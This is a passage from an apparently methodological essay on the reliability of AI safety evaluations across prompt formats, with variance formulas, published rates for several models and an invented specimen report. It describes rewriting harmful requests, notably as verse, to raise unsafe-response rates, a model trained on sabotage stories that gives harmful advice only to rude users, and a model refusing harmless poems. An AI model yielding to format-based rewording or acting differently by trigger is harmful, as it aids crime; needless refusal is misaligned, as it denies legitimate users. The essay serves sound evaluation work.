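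With n formats, two measures of reliability follow, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

relative reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + (σ²mf + σ²e)/n)

absolute reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + (σ²f + σ²mf + σ²e)/n)

Relative reliability applies to rankings. It leaves out σ²f because a format that adds 12 points to every model's score does not change the models' order. Absolute reliability applies to the scores themselves, for example when a company will release a model only if its unsafe-response rate is below 10%. An unusually easy format could let a model pass, so σ²f counts as error.

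In a hypothetical example, σ²m = 0.010, σ²f = 0.015, σ²mf = 0.010 and σ²e = 0.002. The square root of 0.010 is 0.10, so the models' true averages typically lie about 10 percentage points from the overall mean. The formats vary slightly more than the models do.

| | One format | Five formats |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reliability | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.012) = 0.45 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0024) = 0.81 |
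| Absolute reliability | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.027) = 0.27 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.0054) = 0.65 |

A relative reliability of 0.45 supports a ranking of models in the one format tested and very little beyond that. If the terms follow normal distributions, the test would put a random pair of models in the right order about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. At a reliability of 0.81, this rises to about 85%, which is good enough for a general ranking, although models with similar scores could still be in the wrong order.

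Absolute reliability is lower, at 0.27 for one format and 0.65 for five. A score from one format has a typical error of 16 points as an estimate of the model's average over all formats, so it is almost no help in judging whether that average is below 10%. With five formats, the typical error is still 7 points. The evaluators could rank these models with five formats, but they would need 11 to reach an absolute reliability of 0.80, a common target.

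These formulas assume the formats are a sample from a larger set. If a company cares only about the five formats it tested, the model × format term becomes part of what it wants to measure instead of error. The relative reliability in the example then rises from 0.81 to 0.97, but the claim covers only those five formats. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial based on simulated data, Kishore (2026) makes the same point about a fixed panel of model judges and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

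In the rates that Zhou and colleagues published for five models and five versions, the variance is about 0.0014 between models and 0.0001 between versions. Another 0.0010 combines the model-by-version interaction with residual error, because the two can't be separated with only one rate per combination. Relative reliability is 0.57 with one version and 0.87 with five, and absolute reliability is 0.53 and 0.85. In these data, rewriting hardly changed the average rate but affected the models differently. These estimates are rough because there are so few models and versions. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between four prompts was estimated at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

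Schools have long had the same problem with essays. In *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015) had 67 Dutch pupils write three texts in each of four genres, such as persuasive letters and adventure stories. Only 10% of the variance in the marks reflected general writing skill. They concluded that a claim about general skill needs at least three texts in each of four genres, marked by two raters. Marks from very similar tasks, they found, support claims only about the genre of those tasks.

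High reliability does not make a score valid. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated model ratings, and neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with human raters revealed it. The preference appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with text length.

### Mean, range or worst case

Evaluators should publish the score for each format. If they also need a single figure, the right one depends on the claim they are making. The table compares several summaries of the same replies from the study by Zhou and colleagues. All five models are now old.

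| Unsafe-response rate | Original | Mean of five versions | Lowest to highest | Unsafe in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 6.5–14.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% |

A mean is the right summary for ordinary use if evaluators weight each format by how often people use it. The simple mean in the table would describe real use only if all five versions were equally common. The range helps readers whose mix of formats is different or unknown. For example, DeepSeek-V3's mean of 15.7% would mislead someone whose users mostly ask indirect questions, for which the rate was 6.8%.

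A claim about misuse should rest on the worst case because an attacker chooses the format. Even a format that few people use with a chatbot, such as verse, matters if people who want help with a crime can use it. The highest rate in a single version applies to an attacker who uses one format for every request, while the last column applies to one who tries every version of a request until something works. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the third-lowest mean but the highest figure in the last column, because different requests succeeded in different versions.

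The rate measured for the worst format is likely to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy rates. Evaluators can avoid this by using half of the requests to find the worst format and the other half to measure its rate. The share of requests that get an unsafe response in at least one version can only grow as evaluators add versions, so it is comparable between models only if all of them received the same versions.

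### Three objections

There is no complete list of genres and registers from which to draw a sample. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their five versions do not represent any defined population, and three of their four rewrites relied on the same translation software. To study ordinary use, evaluators can sample from a log of real messages. The formats available for misuse have no such limit, so the worst case in a test is only a lower bound. An evaluator can say that at least 30% of harmful requests succeed in some format, but not that at most 30% do. The variety of formats matters more than their number, because ten nearly identical paraphrases will make a model look stable. Evaluators can hold back one very different format and check whether the results from the others predict its score.

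Full crossing is expensive but seldom necessary. Five formats, three judges and ten repeats multiply the number of replies and labels by 150. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, using three wordings of the judges' instructions and three judges, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot to find the main sources of variance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses variance estimates to decide whether an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend needs more repeats, more models or both.

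Evaluators can also spread a fixed number of requests over more formats. In the invented case above, suppose that σ²e comes entirely from the choice of requests and shrinks as their number grows. Sending five times as many requests in one format would raise relative reliability from 0.45 to 0.49. Splitting that same total evenly among five formats would raise it to 0.81. More data in a single format can even mislead evaluators, because the margin of error shrinks around a score that may be unrepresentative. When Messing used one judge with one wording to compare chatbots, the 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100.

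The third objection is that averaging can hide the effect an evaluator would most want to know about. The model trained on stories of sabotage gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. If one user in 100 is rude, the weighted mean is 0.16%, which looks negligible.

Averaging over both answer orders can also make a model that always gives the same letter look undecided. Won and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash always gave the same letter on all 18 of their dilemmas through one form of access. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by publishing the results for each order and each format beside the mean.

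### A specimen report

The following evaluation is invented.

Using requests in four English formats, the evaluators compared how often models P, Q and R help with consumer fraud, first in ordinary use and then when a user picks the format most likely to work. They did not test other languages, other crimes or long conversations.

Three writers wrote each of 300 requests as a plain request, a chat message, a formal letter and a poem. For each request, they also wrote a prose control as long as the poem, and they wrote a harmless counterpart to every text. Two readers who had not seen the originals checked the meaning, intent and speech act, and the evaluators dropped 19 requests that failed this check in at least one format. Each model received every remaining text three times, with default settings.

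Two model judges labelled the replies, and people labelled 400 replies in each format to check the judges. The judges identified 93% of the harmful replies to plain requests and 81% of the harmful replies to poems. The rates below are corrected for the judges' errors in each format. The weights come from a sample of 5,000 customer messages.

| Unsafe-response rate | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
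| Plain request (50% of use) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Chat message (40%) | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| Formal letter (8%) | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Verse (2%) | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| Mean weighted by use | 5.4% | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| Worst format | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| Control: prose as long as the poems | 12% | 9% | 15% |
| *Harmless poems refused* | 3% | 19% | 4% |

The margin of error is about 3 points for the lowest rates and 7 for the highest. Model P gives the fewest unsafe replies in ordinary use. Model Q does best against someone who chooses the format, but partly because it refuses many poems, including harmless ones. Model P's rate of unsafe replies is 26 points higher for verse than for plain requests. Length and vocabulary may explain about 8 of those points, since its rate for the long prose control is 12%.

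The relative reliability of the simple mean over the four formats is 0.34, so the evaluators do not rank the models for formats they did not test.
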